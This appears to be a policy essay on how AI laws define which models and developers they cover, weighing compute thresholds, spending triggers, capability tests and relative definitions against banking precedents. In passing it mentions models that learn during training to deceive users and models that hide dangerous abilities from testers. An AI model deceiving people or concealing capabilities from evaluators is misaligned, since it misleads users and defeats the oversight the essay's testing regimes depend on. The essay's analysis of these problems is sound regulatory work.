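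They start by claiming that training compute is a poor proxy for danger and is getting worse. Besides the problems with reasoning models and counting rules, they raise a new one. Suppose a model above the threshold discovers a much more efficient design, and its developer uses that design to train a second model below the threshold. Should the law cover the second model because of where the idea came from? What about a third model, built on an idea from the second? It's hard to see how counting compute could settle this. But a spending test needs counting rules too. Someone has to decide whether a new data centre, or an engineer who works half-time on AI, counts as research spending.

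The next premise is that no other property of models works better. A law that named dangerous capabilities would be hard to apply, because researchers disagree about how to measure them and such capabilities may first appear during training, when they are hardest to assess. It would also give developers a reason not to look for them. Ball and Ramakrishnan think one of regulation's main purposes is to find out which capabilities are dangerous, so whether it applies shouldn't depend on already knowing that. This seems right for disclosure rules but less convincing for a power to stop a release, because using that power would require some evidence about the model.

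They also argue that rules on how people use AI apply too late and cover too many people. A user can't easily detect that a model learned during training to deceive people. The Texas bill HB 1709, which legislators considered in 2025, would have required risk plans from companies whose AI made decisions affecting people's access to jobs and services. It defined a decision so broadly that a small business might have needed a risk plan to advertise a job on social media. That is a good objection to the Texas bill, but an activity-based rule can be much narrower. For example, a rule for anyone who publishes the weights of a model that can break into computer networks would not affect employers who only use AI to advertise jobs.

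The strongest premise in the case for company rules is that some risks come from the company as a whole rather than any single model. A thief could steal the design of an efficient algorithm before the company has used it in any model. An employee could sabotage safety systems, or dozens of small models working together could do what none could do alone. Rules for individual models would miss these risks. Company rules could instead require regular reports on whatever the company is training or using, so nobody would have to decide when an updated model becomes a new one.

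Finally, they expect the leading companies to change more slowly than the leading models, so legislators would seldom have to revise the trigger. This is probably true of the largest companies, but new companies can rise quickly, as Cursor did in 2026.

Ball and Ramakrishnan consider two objections. The first is that a developer could spread its spending across several companies. They reply that courts and regulators already have ways to look through such structures, such as the common-control tests in bank regulation, and that there are too few frontier developers for one to do this unnoticed. The second is that dangerous capabilities may spread to companies that spend much less. They accept that company rules might then be inadequate, and admit that they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier.

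Banking shows why that second objection matters. Capital rules for banks were rules for entities, and conduits were useful to banks because they were separate entities, though Ball and Ramakrishnan cite financial regulation as a successful example of rules for entities. A laboratory could also do several training runs of 10²⁶ operations a year and stay below a $1 billion spending trigger, since that sum pays for about seven at the chip prices assumed earlier.

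They also mention a hybrid, in which training one model above a compute threshold brings the whole company under the rules. California's SB 53, passed a few months later, comes close to this because a large developer's safety framework and internal-risk summaries cover more than a single release.

### Capability tests and relative definitions

A capability trigger would cover any model that passes a test of dangerous ability. Suppose a law covered models that completed the British testers' 32-step network attack in at least one of ten attempts. Kimi K3 completed it once, so it would be covered. But a model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of failing all ten attempts, so if it passed once and was tested again, it could easily end up not covered. More attempts would make the result more reliable. The law would also have to specify how much computation the model could use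 on each attempt, because more computation can turn a fail into a pass.

Another approach is to compare a model with the best ones available. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts general-purpose models and systems as frontier AI if they trail the best by a year or less. The paper recommends basic outside auditing for all of them, and deeper auditing for the companies closest to the state of the art.

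Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon's Ergo, which by Raschka's estimates were about three and six months behind, would both count as frontier models under this definition, whatever their training compute. The definition would also cover efficient models and models distilled from larger ones, if they scored high enough on the chosen tests.

Under a relative definition, a developer can't know in advance whether its model will be covered, because that depends on what its competitors release. The law would also have to specify whether a secret model inside a laboratory counts as the state of the art. A relative definition also drops old models even if they are still dangerous. The best model of December 2025 could be out of scope a year later, although it would be just as useful to a criminal as before. A relative definition is therefore better for deciding whom to audit than for deciding which models are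 safe to leave alone. The EU's comparison with the most advanced models has the same weakness, as does the top-ten criterion in China's draft export controls.

### California's November 2026 recommendations

On November 18, 2026, California published recommendations that would extend its rules well beyond SB 53. The governor proposes that the state set baseline standards for "all AI companies" and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Under the proposal, state officials could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

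Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) explains that the shutdown power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. Developers of large systems would have to show beforehand that they can shut them down. They would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report critical incidents, and would disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. The state would license auditors and might assign them to companies. A staff member at the evaluator METR told a state hearing in October that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories that hire them, which is a good argument for having the state assign them.

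| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| SB 53's transparency and incident reports | In force |
| SB 813, a framework for independent verification organisations | Signed in September 2026 |
| AB 1405, a registry and standards for AI auditors | Signed in September 2026 |
| Baseline standards for all AI companies | Only proposed |
| Compulsory independent testing | Only proposed |
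| Emergency shutdown authority | Only proposed |
| Limits on recursive self-improvement | Only proposed |

Legislators can introduce new bills from December 7. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, has promised to move quickly, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

The proposed limit on recursive self-improvement is activity-based, since it concerns what a developer does with AI, whatever the size of the model. The proposed shutdown power resembles designation, because officials would act against one system after judging it dangerous. They would have to act within hours, so a hearing would probably have to come afterwards. A shutdown order also couldn't stop downloaded copies of an open-weight model from running.

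If "all" is meant literally, the baseline standards would remove the perimeter between AI companies. A two-person company that fine-tunes a model to read invoices would then have to meet the same standards as OpenAI. This could work if the standards required very little of low-risk companies. If they required every company to have an outside audit, legislators would soon come under pressure to add a size limit, which would create a new perimeter for the state to enforce.

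### Four triggers compared

| | Compute line | Entity trigger | Capability test | Activity rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can a developer tell in advance? | Usually, before training | Usually, from its budget | No, it has to test the model | Yes, if the law describes the activity clearly |
| Can outsiders verify it? | Partly, from chip records | Yes, with access to audited accounts | Yes, with good access to the model | Easily for public releases, with difficulty for internal use |
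| What escapes? | Efficient models, small students and groups of small models | Dangerous models from companies that spend less | Abilities nobody tested for, or that the model hid | Harmful activities the law doesn't mention |
| Who is needlessly caught? | Developers of large but harmless models | Big spenders whose models are well behind the frontier | Few, if the test measures real danger | Many small users, if the activity is common |

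An independent laboratory that trains an efficient model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spends $200 million a year would fall below California's compute threshold and the $1 billion spending trigger. A capability test would catch the model if it were dangerous, but only if someone ran the test. An activity rule for publishing powerful weights would apply if the laboratory released them, but not if it kept the model for its own use.

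The capability test comes closest to measuring what the law is meant to regulate, and the main objection to it is that developers would avoid looking for dangerous abilities. Compulsory independent testing would largely remove that objection, because developers would no longer decide whether to look. But testers can't examine every model, so a compute or spending threshold is still useful for choosing which to test first, and a power to designate can cover models that fall below it.

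The American Council's experience suggests that designation should impose only a light duty at first. If a designated laboratory only had to give independent testers access to its model for a few weeks, it would have much less reason to sue than an insurer facing $150 million a year in costs. The regulator could also decide faster, because it would only need to show that the model deserved a closer look. Heavier duties could depend on the test results and expire unless the regulator renewed them.

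## Updating and indexing thresholds

As prices rise each year, a bank threshold set in dollars covers smaller banks than legislators intended, and a price index measures how far it has drifted. A compute threshold can go out of date in two directions at once, and no index measures either of them well.

Improving algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold over time. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months (the middle estimate given earlier), a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP has to fall to 10²⁵ after about 27 months to keep covering models with that capability.

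Growth in training compute is a reason to raise a threshold over time. In 2025 leading developers were increasing their pre-training compute at least fourfold a year. A developer whose largest run is 10²⁵ FLOP when the leaders' is 10²⁶ would pass 10²⁶ in about 20 months if its compute also grew fourfold a year. By then the leaders would be at 10²⁷, so the developer would be no closer to the frontier, but its model would count as a frontier model under a threshold fixed at 10²⁶.

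Whether to raise or lower the threshold therefore depends on its purpose. It should fall if the aim is to catch every model that could help someone build a weapon, and rise if the aim is to regulate only a handful of leading companies. SB 53 has both aims, since its duties concern catastrophic risk but its definitions are meant to pick out developers at the frontier.

Lowering a compute threshold to track the same capability also places a growing burden on small developers. At the chip prices assumed earlier, a run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $139 million. If a dollar also buys 40% more computation each year, which is not an extreme assumption, matching that run's result 27 months later would cost about $6.6 million.

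### How many models will cross

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, projected how much compute developers would use for training and how they would divide it among models of different sizes. Their ranges for the two fixed thresholds are 90% confidence intervals.

| Definition | Forecast |
| --- | --- |
| More than 10²⁵ FLOP | 103–306 models by the end of 2028 |
| More than 10²⁶ FLOP | 45–148 models by the end of 2028 |
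| Within a factor of ten of the largest run to date | 14–16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028 (median forecasts) |

Each year, more new models are expected to exceed either fixed compute threshold than the year before. A threshold set relative to the largest training run is expected to cover roughly the same number of new models each year, because it rises as the largest run grows.

Counts to date are compatible with the forecast for the 10²⁵ threshold. Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above that threshold by June 2025, a little over two years after GPT-4, or about 13 a year. Reaching even the bottom of the forecast range by the end of 2028 would take about 21 new models a year after June 2025, and reaching the top would take about 79.

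The higher threshold, 10²⁶, is harder to judge. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* names xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, as the first model above it, and cites an Epoch AI projection of roughly 30 notable models by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. But most of Anthropic's 2026 releases were below 10²⁶, if McCandlish's disclosure is right. If other leading developers have also become more efficient, the count will fall below these projections, and some of the models under the threshold will be among the best in the world. A low count could then look like evidence that the threshold still covers the few models it was meant to cover, when it no longer captures the frontier.

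A count of models overstates how many companies a rule affects. One developer can release ten models above the compute threshold in a year, and under SB 53 it would write one safety framework for all of them.

### Who can change the number

| Mechanism | Who decides | What it can change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 51(3) | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | The compute line, and other indicators of high capability |
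| SB 53 as enacted | The Legislature, after a yearly report from the Department of Technology | Anything, by passing a new law |
| SB 53 as of July 2025 | The attorney general, by regulation | The definition of a large developer |
| SB 1047 (vetoed), compute | The Government Operations Agency, by regulation | The compute line, from 2027 |
| SB 1047 (vetoed), dollars | Nobody, since the adjustment was automatic | The cost floors and damage figures, in line with California's consumer prices |
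| A line relative to the largest run | Nobody, once the law sets the ratio | The compute line |

Of all current regulators, the European Commission has the strongest power to update a compute threshold. It can amend the threshold by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council blocks it within three months, a period either can extend by another three. The AI Act gives algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as examples of reasons to do so. Better algorithms can justify lowering the threshold because they make models below it more dangerous, while cheaper hardware can justify raising it because more ordinary models end up above it, and the Commission would have to decide which matters more.

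California's process is slower. The California Department of Technology must send the Legislature its first recommendations by January 1, 2027, and it accepted public comments until the end of May 2026. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, as published by Public.Law, requires the department to review whether "frontier model" covers models at the frontier, "frontier developer" covers developers at the frontier, and "large frontier developer" covers well-resourced ones. The department has to consider how simple the definitions are to apply, how early developers can tell whether they are covered, and whether outsiders can verify this. It also has to consider international standards and comments from academics, industry and the open-source community. If a federal law adopts a definition, the department must align with it as far as SB 53's purposes allow.

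None of these criteria covers how dangerous a model below the threshold might be. The department could still consider that danger by relying on the law's purposes or on the scientific literature that the definitions are supposed to reflect. But a literal reader of "at the frontier" would look mainly at who is ahead.

Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) presents the review as a way to keep the law's scope from widening as more models cross the fixed threshold. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argues that the law's value depends partly on whether California keeps updating its definition of "frontier" as new firms become more capable. In both accounts, the pressure would come from growth in the number of covered developers, but McCandlish's disclosure suggests that the opposite problem is more urgent.

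Even a good recommendation will take time to have any effect. If the department reports on January 1, 2027, and the Legislature passes a bill that year, the new threshold would normally apply from January 2028, two years after SB 53 came into force. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, it would halve three times in those two years, leaving the old threshold eight times too high to cover the capability it covered at the start.

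An earlier version of SB 53 would have allowed quicker updates to the definition of a large developer. In July 2025 the bill let the attorney general change that definition by regulation, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. By September the bill's author had replaced that power with the department's report, one of several changes that the committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) attributes to opponents' concerns. Their worry was reasonable, because an elected prosecutor could have widened the group of companies that the same office sues. But that is a reason to give the power to a different agency, and the Legislature didn't give it to any agency.

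SB 1047 took roughly that approach. According to the California Legislature's digest, the Government Operations Agency would have updated the definition of a covered model every year by regulation. If the agency missed the first deadline, the original figures would have stayed in force until it acted, according to the text in AGORA. That default avoids a gap in the law, but it also means that an agency could raise the capability level at which the law applies by not acting.

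### Dollar floors and relative lines

SB 1047 also required a covered model to have cost more than $100 million in compute, and adjusted that figure for inflation from 2026. Because computing gets cheaper while other prices rise, the adjustment would have let models use even more compute before they were covered.

At the chip prices assumed earlier, $100 million buys 7.2 × 10²⁵ operations, so today the 10²⁶ compute line would have determined which models the bill covered. If inflation is 3% and a dollar buys 40% more computation each year, the inflation-indexed $100 million floor will correspond to 1.04 × 10²⁶ operations after one year, already above the compute line, and to about 4.5 × 10²⁶ after five. The bill's effective threshold would then have risen every year, whatever the agency decided about compute, and models with a given capability would have fallen below it sooner. Legislators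 who want to spare small firms can do so more directly with a test of firm size.

According to Kumar and Manning's forecast, a line set at a tenth of the largest run would keep the number of covered models steady. No official would need to update it. But it would move even further from any fixed level of danger. If the largest run grows fourfold a year, the line rises about 23-fold in 27 months, while each operation becomes ten times as effective. A model just below the line would then be as capable as one trained at the start with more than 200 times the original threshold's compute.

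If the threshold is a tenth of the largest training run, one company could also change it for everyone else. When the largest run is 10²⁷ FLOP, the threshold is 10²⁶. A company that then trains a model with 10²⁸ FLOP raises the threshold to 10²⁷ and releases competitors below it from their duties. If the company keeps the run secret, neither the regulator nor the competitors know what the threshold is. Like other relative definitions, this one is better for choosing which developers to test than for deciding which to exempt.

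The Center for Data Innovation instead recommends that Congress have CAISI write a definition based on capabilities relevant to the risks, in consultation with companies, and update it regularly. This definition would have the weaknesses of any capability trigger, but CAISI would be responsible for keeping it current.

### The $250 billion bank threshold

In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act put bank groups with at least $50 billion in assets under stricter Federal Reserve standards, such as stress tests and rules on how much they hold in easily sold assets. Banks complained that the threshold covered regional lenders whose failure would not endanger the financial system. Greg Becker, chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank, told a Senate committee in 2015 that the threshold should be higher. Congress raised it to $250 billion in May 2018. The Federal Reserve could still apply the stricter standards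 to groups with $100 billion to $250 billion in assets, but in 2019 it chose much lighter versions for them.

This increase was far larger than indexing would have produced. Consumer prices had risen by about 15% since 2010, so an inflation-adjusted threshold would have been about $58 billion, and only about $69 billion even in March 2023.

Silicon Valley Bank's parent group grew from $71 billion in assets at the end of 2019 to $211 billion at the end of 2021. The bank put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On March 9, 2023, the day after it announced losses on a bond sale, customers withdrew about $42 billion, roughly a quarter of its deposits. By the next morning, when regulators closed the bank, customers had asked for another $100 billion. The bank had about $209 billion in assets, and Congress had raised the threshold on the theory that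 banks of this size generally didn't pose a systemic risk. Two days after the closure, the government guaranteed all the bank's deposits, including those above the insurance limit, because it judged that the failure did pose such a risk.

The Federal Reserve's *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), led by its vice chair for supervision, Michael Barr, blamed the bank's managers first. It also found that supervisors had underestimated the bank's problems as it grew, and had not forced it to fix the ones they found. The bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as its peers. The review concluded that lighter rules and less assertive supervision after 2018 had reduced the chance of preventing the failure.

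People still disagree about whether the old rules would have helped. The review estimated that under the earlier liquidity rule, which requires enough easily sold assets to cover 30 days of assumed withdrawals, the bank would have been about 9% short in December 2022 and 17% in February 2023. Bill Nelson of the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, calculated that the bank would have met the requirement, while Greg Feldberg of Yale calculated that it would not have. Michelle Bowman, another Federal Reserve governor, blamed bad management and weak supervision instead of the new rules.

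The liquidity rule would not have saved the bank once the run had started, because no such rule is designed for customers trying to withdraw most of their deposits in two days. The stress tests might not have helped much either, since the Federal Reserve's severe scenario for 2022 assumed falling interest rates. The better argument for the old threshold is that it would have subjected the bank to stricter standards for years before it failed, since the bank passed $50 billion at about the time Congress changed the law. Under the new rules, its first supervisory stress test was not due until 2024.

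Timing matters even more for AI than for banks, because a developer can cross a threshold in one training run. The Federal Reserve had the power to apply stricter rules to a $209 billion bank and had decided not to use it, which weakens the argument that a regulator with power to adjust a threshold will keep it at the right level.

Bank regulators have since begun to adjust thresholds automatically. In November 2025 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted a rule that raised many of its dollar thresholds and tied them to consumer prices, normally with a new calculation every two years. The rule raised the size at which a bank needs an annual independent audit from $500 million to $1 billion. Indexing keeps inflation from gradually tightening the rules without a vote, and it gives banks less reason to lobby for one large increase like the one in 2018.

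A compute threshold could in principle have a similar formula, but estimates of algorithmic progress are too uncertain. The compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves over time, and after two years the fastest and slowest plausible halving times would give thresholds that differ by a factor of about eight. Developers and safety groups would argue over the difference, and both could cite the same research.

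### The dispute over 10²⁵

Anthropic confirmed on October 16, 2026, that it was circulating a draft federal AI safety bill, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). The draft targeted large developers and classified their models as frontier models at 10²⁵ FLOP or more, which is the same threshold as the EU's and a tenth of the American states'.

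David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to President Trump, objected the next day. He wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On November 30, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, again called for federal legislation, Sacks added that well-funded laboratories could absorb the costs more easily than small ones. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that he put leading models at about 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

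Safety advocates attacked the same draft for being too weak. The government could block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). Changing the compute threshold would not answer the advocates' complaint, which was about what the government could do to a covered model. By October 20, Anthropic had promised to revise the draft, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

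Sacks is right that a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, on its own, is within a startup's reach. A training run of that size costs about $14 million today, and will cost about $2.6 million in five years if a dollar buys 40% more computation each year. By the earlier estimates, both of Cursor's Composer 2 models were already above 10²⁵ FLOP. A large developer's assumed compliance cost of $7 million a year is 5% of the cost of a run at 10²⁶ FLOP, but half the cost of one at 10²⁵.

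His objection is much weaker against a bill limited to large developers. Under a size test like California's, set at $500 million in revenue, a startup that spent $14 million on a training run would normally be exempt until it became a big company. A fixed revenue figure will also catch more companies over time, but because it is in dollars, legislators can fix that by indexing it to inflation.

The comparison with 10²⁷ is also misleading. The largest models may well have used that much compute, but most of a leading developer's 2026 releases apparently used less than a tenth of it. A threshold high enough to satisfy Sacks would exempt many of the models the bill is about.

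### Who gains from each line

| Line | Who gains | Who bears more of the cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10²⁶, fixed | Startups, and leading developers whose efficient models stay below it | Anyone who trains very large models, even mediocre ones |
| 10²⁵, for developers of any size | Large laboratories that already have safety staff | Startups and university groups |
| 10²⁵, for large developers only | Startups, and rich laboratories with few sales if the size test uses revenue | Large companies, including those well behind the frontier |
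| A tenth of the largest run | Everyone well behind the leader | The few developers with the largest budgets |

Anthropic would benefit somewhat from a lower threshold, because it already does much of the required work and some of its competitors don't. But a lower threshold would also be more likely to cover its own models. The fixed 10²⁶ threshold is currently more convenient for Anthropic, since it exempts most of the models the company released in 2026 from transparency reports. Sacks's position also suits investors in startups. These interests don't make the arguments wrong, but they are reasons to prefer a rule whose effects outsiders can check.

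Of these options, a 10²⁵ threshold with a company size test seems the best for now. It covers more of the efficient models and spares the companies least able to pay the fixed costs. It still misses a dangerous model from a small laboratory, which only a power to designate could cover. At the eight-month rate, the threshold will also need another tenfold cut by early 2029 to maintain the same coverage.

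## Where the comparison with shadow banking fails

The comparison with shadow banking amounts to an argument in four steps:

1. AI rules make it more expensive to develop a model inside the regulatory perimeter than outside it.
2. Developers have close substitutes outside the perimeter.
3. They will therefore move there.
4. The risk will come back to the public.

All four steps held for bank-sponsored conduits. In AI, developers have close substitutes, but the cost gap is small and nobody has shown that it makes them switch. The public bears the risk whether or not they switch.

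### The cost of staying inside

The duties in the three American state laws mostly take staff time. The earlier guess was that they would cost a large developer $7 million a year, while the chips for one training run of 10²⁶ operations cost about $139 million. Conduits, by contrast, would have lost money without their exemption.

A gap this small could still matter to a developer close to the threshold. If a company plans a run of 10²⁶ operations and stops at 9 × 10²⁵, it gives up about five weeks of algorithmic progress, assuming that the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months. A company planning 10²⁷ operations would give up more than two years of progress to stop at the same point, which the saving on compliance would not justify.

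Even a developer close to the threshold usually gains little by staying under it. A startup with little revenue would avoid only a basic transparency report and a duty to report incidents. A large developer that already has one frontier model must keep its safety framework regardless, so keeping its next model under the threshold saves little more than the paperwork for that model. Only a large company about to train its first frontier model would save close to the full $7 million.

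A law that delayed releases could cost developers much more. Suppose compulsory testing delays a model with annual sales of $5 billion by one month. If that month's sales are lost rather than postponed, and the developer keeps 20 cents of every dollar, the delay costs it $83 million, about twelve times the assumed cost of compliance. The Governor of California has proposed compulsory independent testing, so the cost gap could become large enough to matter, depending on how long the tests take.

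### Substitutes that are already frontier models

A borrower can spend a shadow bank's dollars exactly like a bank's. AI models are less interchangeable, and a distilled model often does worse than its teacher on unusual problems. But some models below the American threshold are leading products.

According to McCandlish, most of Anthropic's 2026 releases were below the threshold. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, adds that many were well below it and that the compute totals include reinforcement learning and other post-training. This rules out the explanation that the totals were low because Anthropic had counted only pre-training. Vladimir Nesov notes in a reply that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still be above the threshold.

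European officials noticed the same thing earlier. In 2025 Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, told the legal news service Out-Law that DeepSeek had reached frontier capabilities with less compute. He also said that many models were probably above the EU's threshold, so the Commission had to worry about models on both sides of it.

Substitutes are therefore at least as good in AI as they were in finance, where commercial paper issued by conduits needed a bank's guarantee to sell well. But regulation did little to create the substitutes in AI, which weakens the inference that developers will move because of the rule just because they can.

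Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a newsletter essay from spring 2024, explains why avoiding a threshold is hard to distinguish from ordinary cost-cutting. Some bank rules depend on size, and companies generally want to grow, so a bank that stays small to avoid a rule gives up growth. AI developers, by contrast, want to use less compute anyway because it costs money. The essay's example is a model from the Canadian company Cohere that outperformed the original GPT-4 with about one-eighteenth as many parameters. A threshold gives developers another reason to economise, but at current prices it is a minor one.

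### What economists found in the mortgage market

Shadow banks nearly doubled their share of new US home loans between 2007 and 2015. Banks faced heavier regulation after the financial crisis, and online fintech lenders were offering faster applications, so either could have caused the shift. Buchak, Matvos and colleagues tried to separate the two effects in *Fintech, regulatory arbitrage, and the rise of shadow banks* (2018).

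They used four burdens that fell on banks more heavily in some places than in others:

- higher capital requirements
- tougher treatment of mortgage servicing rights, which entitle a company to collect borrowers' payments for a fee
- lawsuits over mortgages
- a change of supervisor, when one federal agency closed and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency took over its banks

For each burden, they used *difference-in-differences*, which compares changes in heavily affected areas with changes in lightly affected ones. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the shadow banks' share rises by 20 percentage points in areas where local banks are heavily affected and by 12 points elsewhere. National trends, such as better software, should raise the share in both groups of areas. The extra 8 points are the estimated effect of the heavier burden, provided that the two groups would otherwise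 have changed alike.

In all four comparisons, banks lent less where they faced more constraints, and shadow banks filled part of the gap. Buchak and colleagues then used a model of the whole market to attribute roughly 60% of shadow banking's growth to regulation and 30% to technology. An earlier draft put the figures at up to 55% and 35%, according to Chicago Booth's *What’s Driving the Growth in ‘Shadow Banking’*. The split is less certain than the local comparisons, because Buchak and colleagues had to use banks' behavior to infer how much regulation held them back.

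The technology share was also real. Fintech lenders charged about 0.14 to 0.16 percentage points more than other lenders, so their customers seem to have paid for convenience. The lenders weren't just passing on savings from lighter rules.

The 60% figure does not apply to AI, because the burdens on mortgage banks were large enough to make them lend less, while there is no sign that AI transparency laws have made leading developers train less.

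### What an AI version of the study would need

Economists could study the mortgage market because US law makes most mortgage lenders above a certain size report their loans, whether or not they are banks. To study AI in the same way, someone would have to collect dates and training compute, counted by a common method, for models above and below the threshold. The American state laws require nothing from a developer whose models are all below it.

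The study would also need a rule that burdens some developers more than others for reasons unrelated to technology. Mortgage lending happens in thousands of local markets, but a frontier developer sells the same model almost everywhere, so California's law reached all the large developers on the same day. The $500 million revenue test creates some variation, but few companies near that figure train models this large. Chinese developers that don't sell in Europe might be a comparison group for the EU's AI Act, but American chip controls also limit their compute.

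The small number of models would also make it hard to tell whether they bunch just below the threshold. Suppose ten models fall within 20% of 10²⁶ FLOP. If no developer were avoiding the threshold and runs were spread evenly across that range, about five should be on each side. But a split at least as uneven as eight to two, in either direction, would still happen by chance 11% of the time. Researchers would probably have to combine several years of releases, and by then the technology and perhaps the threshold would have changed.

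A single internal document could settle the matter. For example, an email telling engineers to stop a training run at 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations because of SB 53 would be better evidence than any of these statistics.

### No documented case of threshold avoidance

As of early December 2026, there is no publicly documented case of a developer keeping a model below a compute threshold because of a law.

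The lack of cases is only weak evidence that no developer has deliberately stopped short of a threshold. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models only since August. A developer that did stop short would have no reason to announce it, and could easily say it wanted to save money. Still, given both the lack of cases and the small cost gap, deliberate avoidance is probably rare so far.

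Changing a law's coverage has been easier than training models to avoid it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reports that, as concessions to SB 53's opponents, the bill's author raised the revenue test, excluded foundation models below the compute threshold and dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030. Lancieri expects companies to try to capture the rules as well as exploit differences between them. Such lobbying can leave as many models outside the law as changes to training can, but a study of training runs would not show it.

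Developers don't always want lighter rules, either. OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 after opposing it, as Constantin points out. It may have hoped to repair its reputation or prevent stricter rules, but a company that mainly wanted to escape the law would be unlikely to ask the state to extend it.

### How the harm spreads

Shadow banks failed through runs, and heavy borrowing left them little capital to absorb losses. Their forced sales pushed down the prices of similar assets that others held, and the banks that had guaranteed them had to pay.

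The danger therefore grew with the amount of money outside the rules. If regulators had kept 95% of the $1.3 trillion of conduit paper under full capital requirements, $65 billion would have remained outside. Even a 15% loss on that would have been less than $10 billion, which the sponsoring banks could probably have absorbed between them.

Leaving a small share of the market outside the rules can be a minor problem in finance but a serious one in AI. If a law covers 19 out of 20 models that could help someone make a biological weapon, an attacker may need only the one it leaves out.

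Some AI harms grow with scale. A criminal who runs a million scam conversations needs many more chips than one who runs ten. Thousands of companies could also depend on the same model and suffer from the same flaw at once, which is closer to how losses spread between banks. But the catastrophic risks that SB 53 addresses include harms that one copy of a model could help cause.

AI models also differ from loans in that they can be copied. A loan is a claim on a particular borrower and ends when the borrower repays or defaults. Most conduit paper fell due within a month, so the market could shrink quickly once buyers left. A rule change could also bring existing assets back onto banks' balance sheets, as happened in 2010.

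Regulators could repair banking rules after a crisis, but no new law can recall copies of published model weights. The weights don't expire, and copying them leaves the original intact. The useful time to act on a dangerous open-weight model is therefore before publication.

An old model's hacking skills lose some of their value over time because defenders fix known software flaws, but its knowledge of biology probably stays useful for longer.

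The last step of the argument, that the risk "comes back" to the public, also fits AI badly. Conduit losses reached the public through guarantees and bailouts, whereas a model that harms an outsider harms that person directly. This can happen even when no one has avoided the rules, as the Hugging Face break-in showed.

### What a government could withhold

Banks depend on deposit insurance and central bank lending, so a regulator that can threaten to withdraw this support has power over them every day.

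Even lenders outside the regulatory perimeter may need public support. Chicago Booth notes that fintech mortgage lenders relied almost entirely on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy or guarantee home loans. The two companies could set conditions for the loans they accepted, regardless of who had made the loans.

AI developers depend on other things:

| What a government could restrict | Who depends on it | Who escapes |
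| --- | --- | --- |
| Central bank lending and deposit insurance | Banks, especially in a run | Lenders that can fund themselves elsewhere |
| Advanced chips | Anyone training a large model | Companies that already have chips, or need few |
| Cloud access | Developers that rent their computers | Developers with their own data centres |
| Government contracts | Companies that want the revenue | Companies that can do without it, including many foreign ones |

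Chips are the most promising of these, because every developer needs them. But a government can't easily take back a chip after the sale, while a central bank can refuse the next loan. Control over chips also weakens as models become more efficient and need fewer of them. backslashN raises this concern about Plan A, a proposal that would let researchers publish better algorithms on the assumption that governments could monitor every computing cluster large enough to exploit them. If 10²⁵ FLOP is enough for a dangerous model, 10,000 chips could train one in about a month, assuming 10¹⁵ operations a second each and 40% utilisation, and monitoring every cluster of that size would be a much larger job.

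Cloud access is more like central bank support, because the developer needs it throughout training. The US executive order of 2023, now revoked, tried to use that dependence. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the order imposed reporting duties on cloud companies with clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second and fast enough internal networks. At the speed assumed above, that means more than 100,000 chips. But a developer with 40,000 chips, too few for the cloud rule to cover, could have reached the order's reporting threshold for models, 10²⁶ operations, in about ten weeks.

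Where developers rent computing power, requiring cloud companies to know what their large customers are training seems worthwhile. It is the nearest AI equivalent to the power regulators have over banks, though weaker. But some of the largest developers, such as Google and Amazon, are also cloud companies, so they would be reporting on themselves.

### Accounts that outsiders can compare

American banks file quarterly reports on a standard form, so supervisors and economists can compare banks. AI developers file nothing similar. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* found "systemic opacity" in important areas, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that no compute-threshold regime had an independent technical way to verify what developers report.

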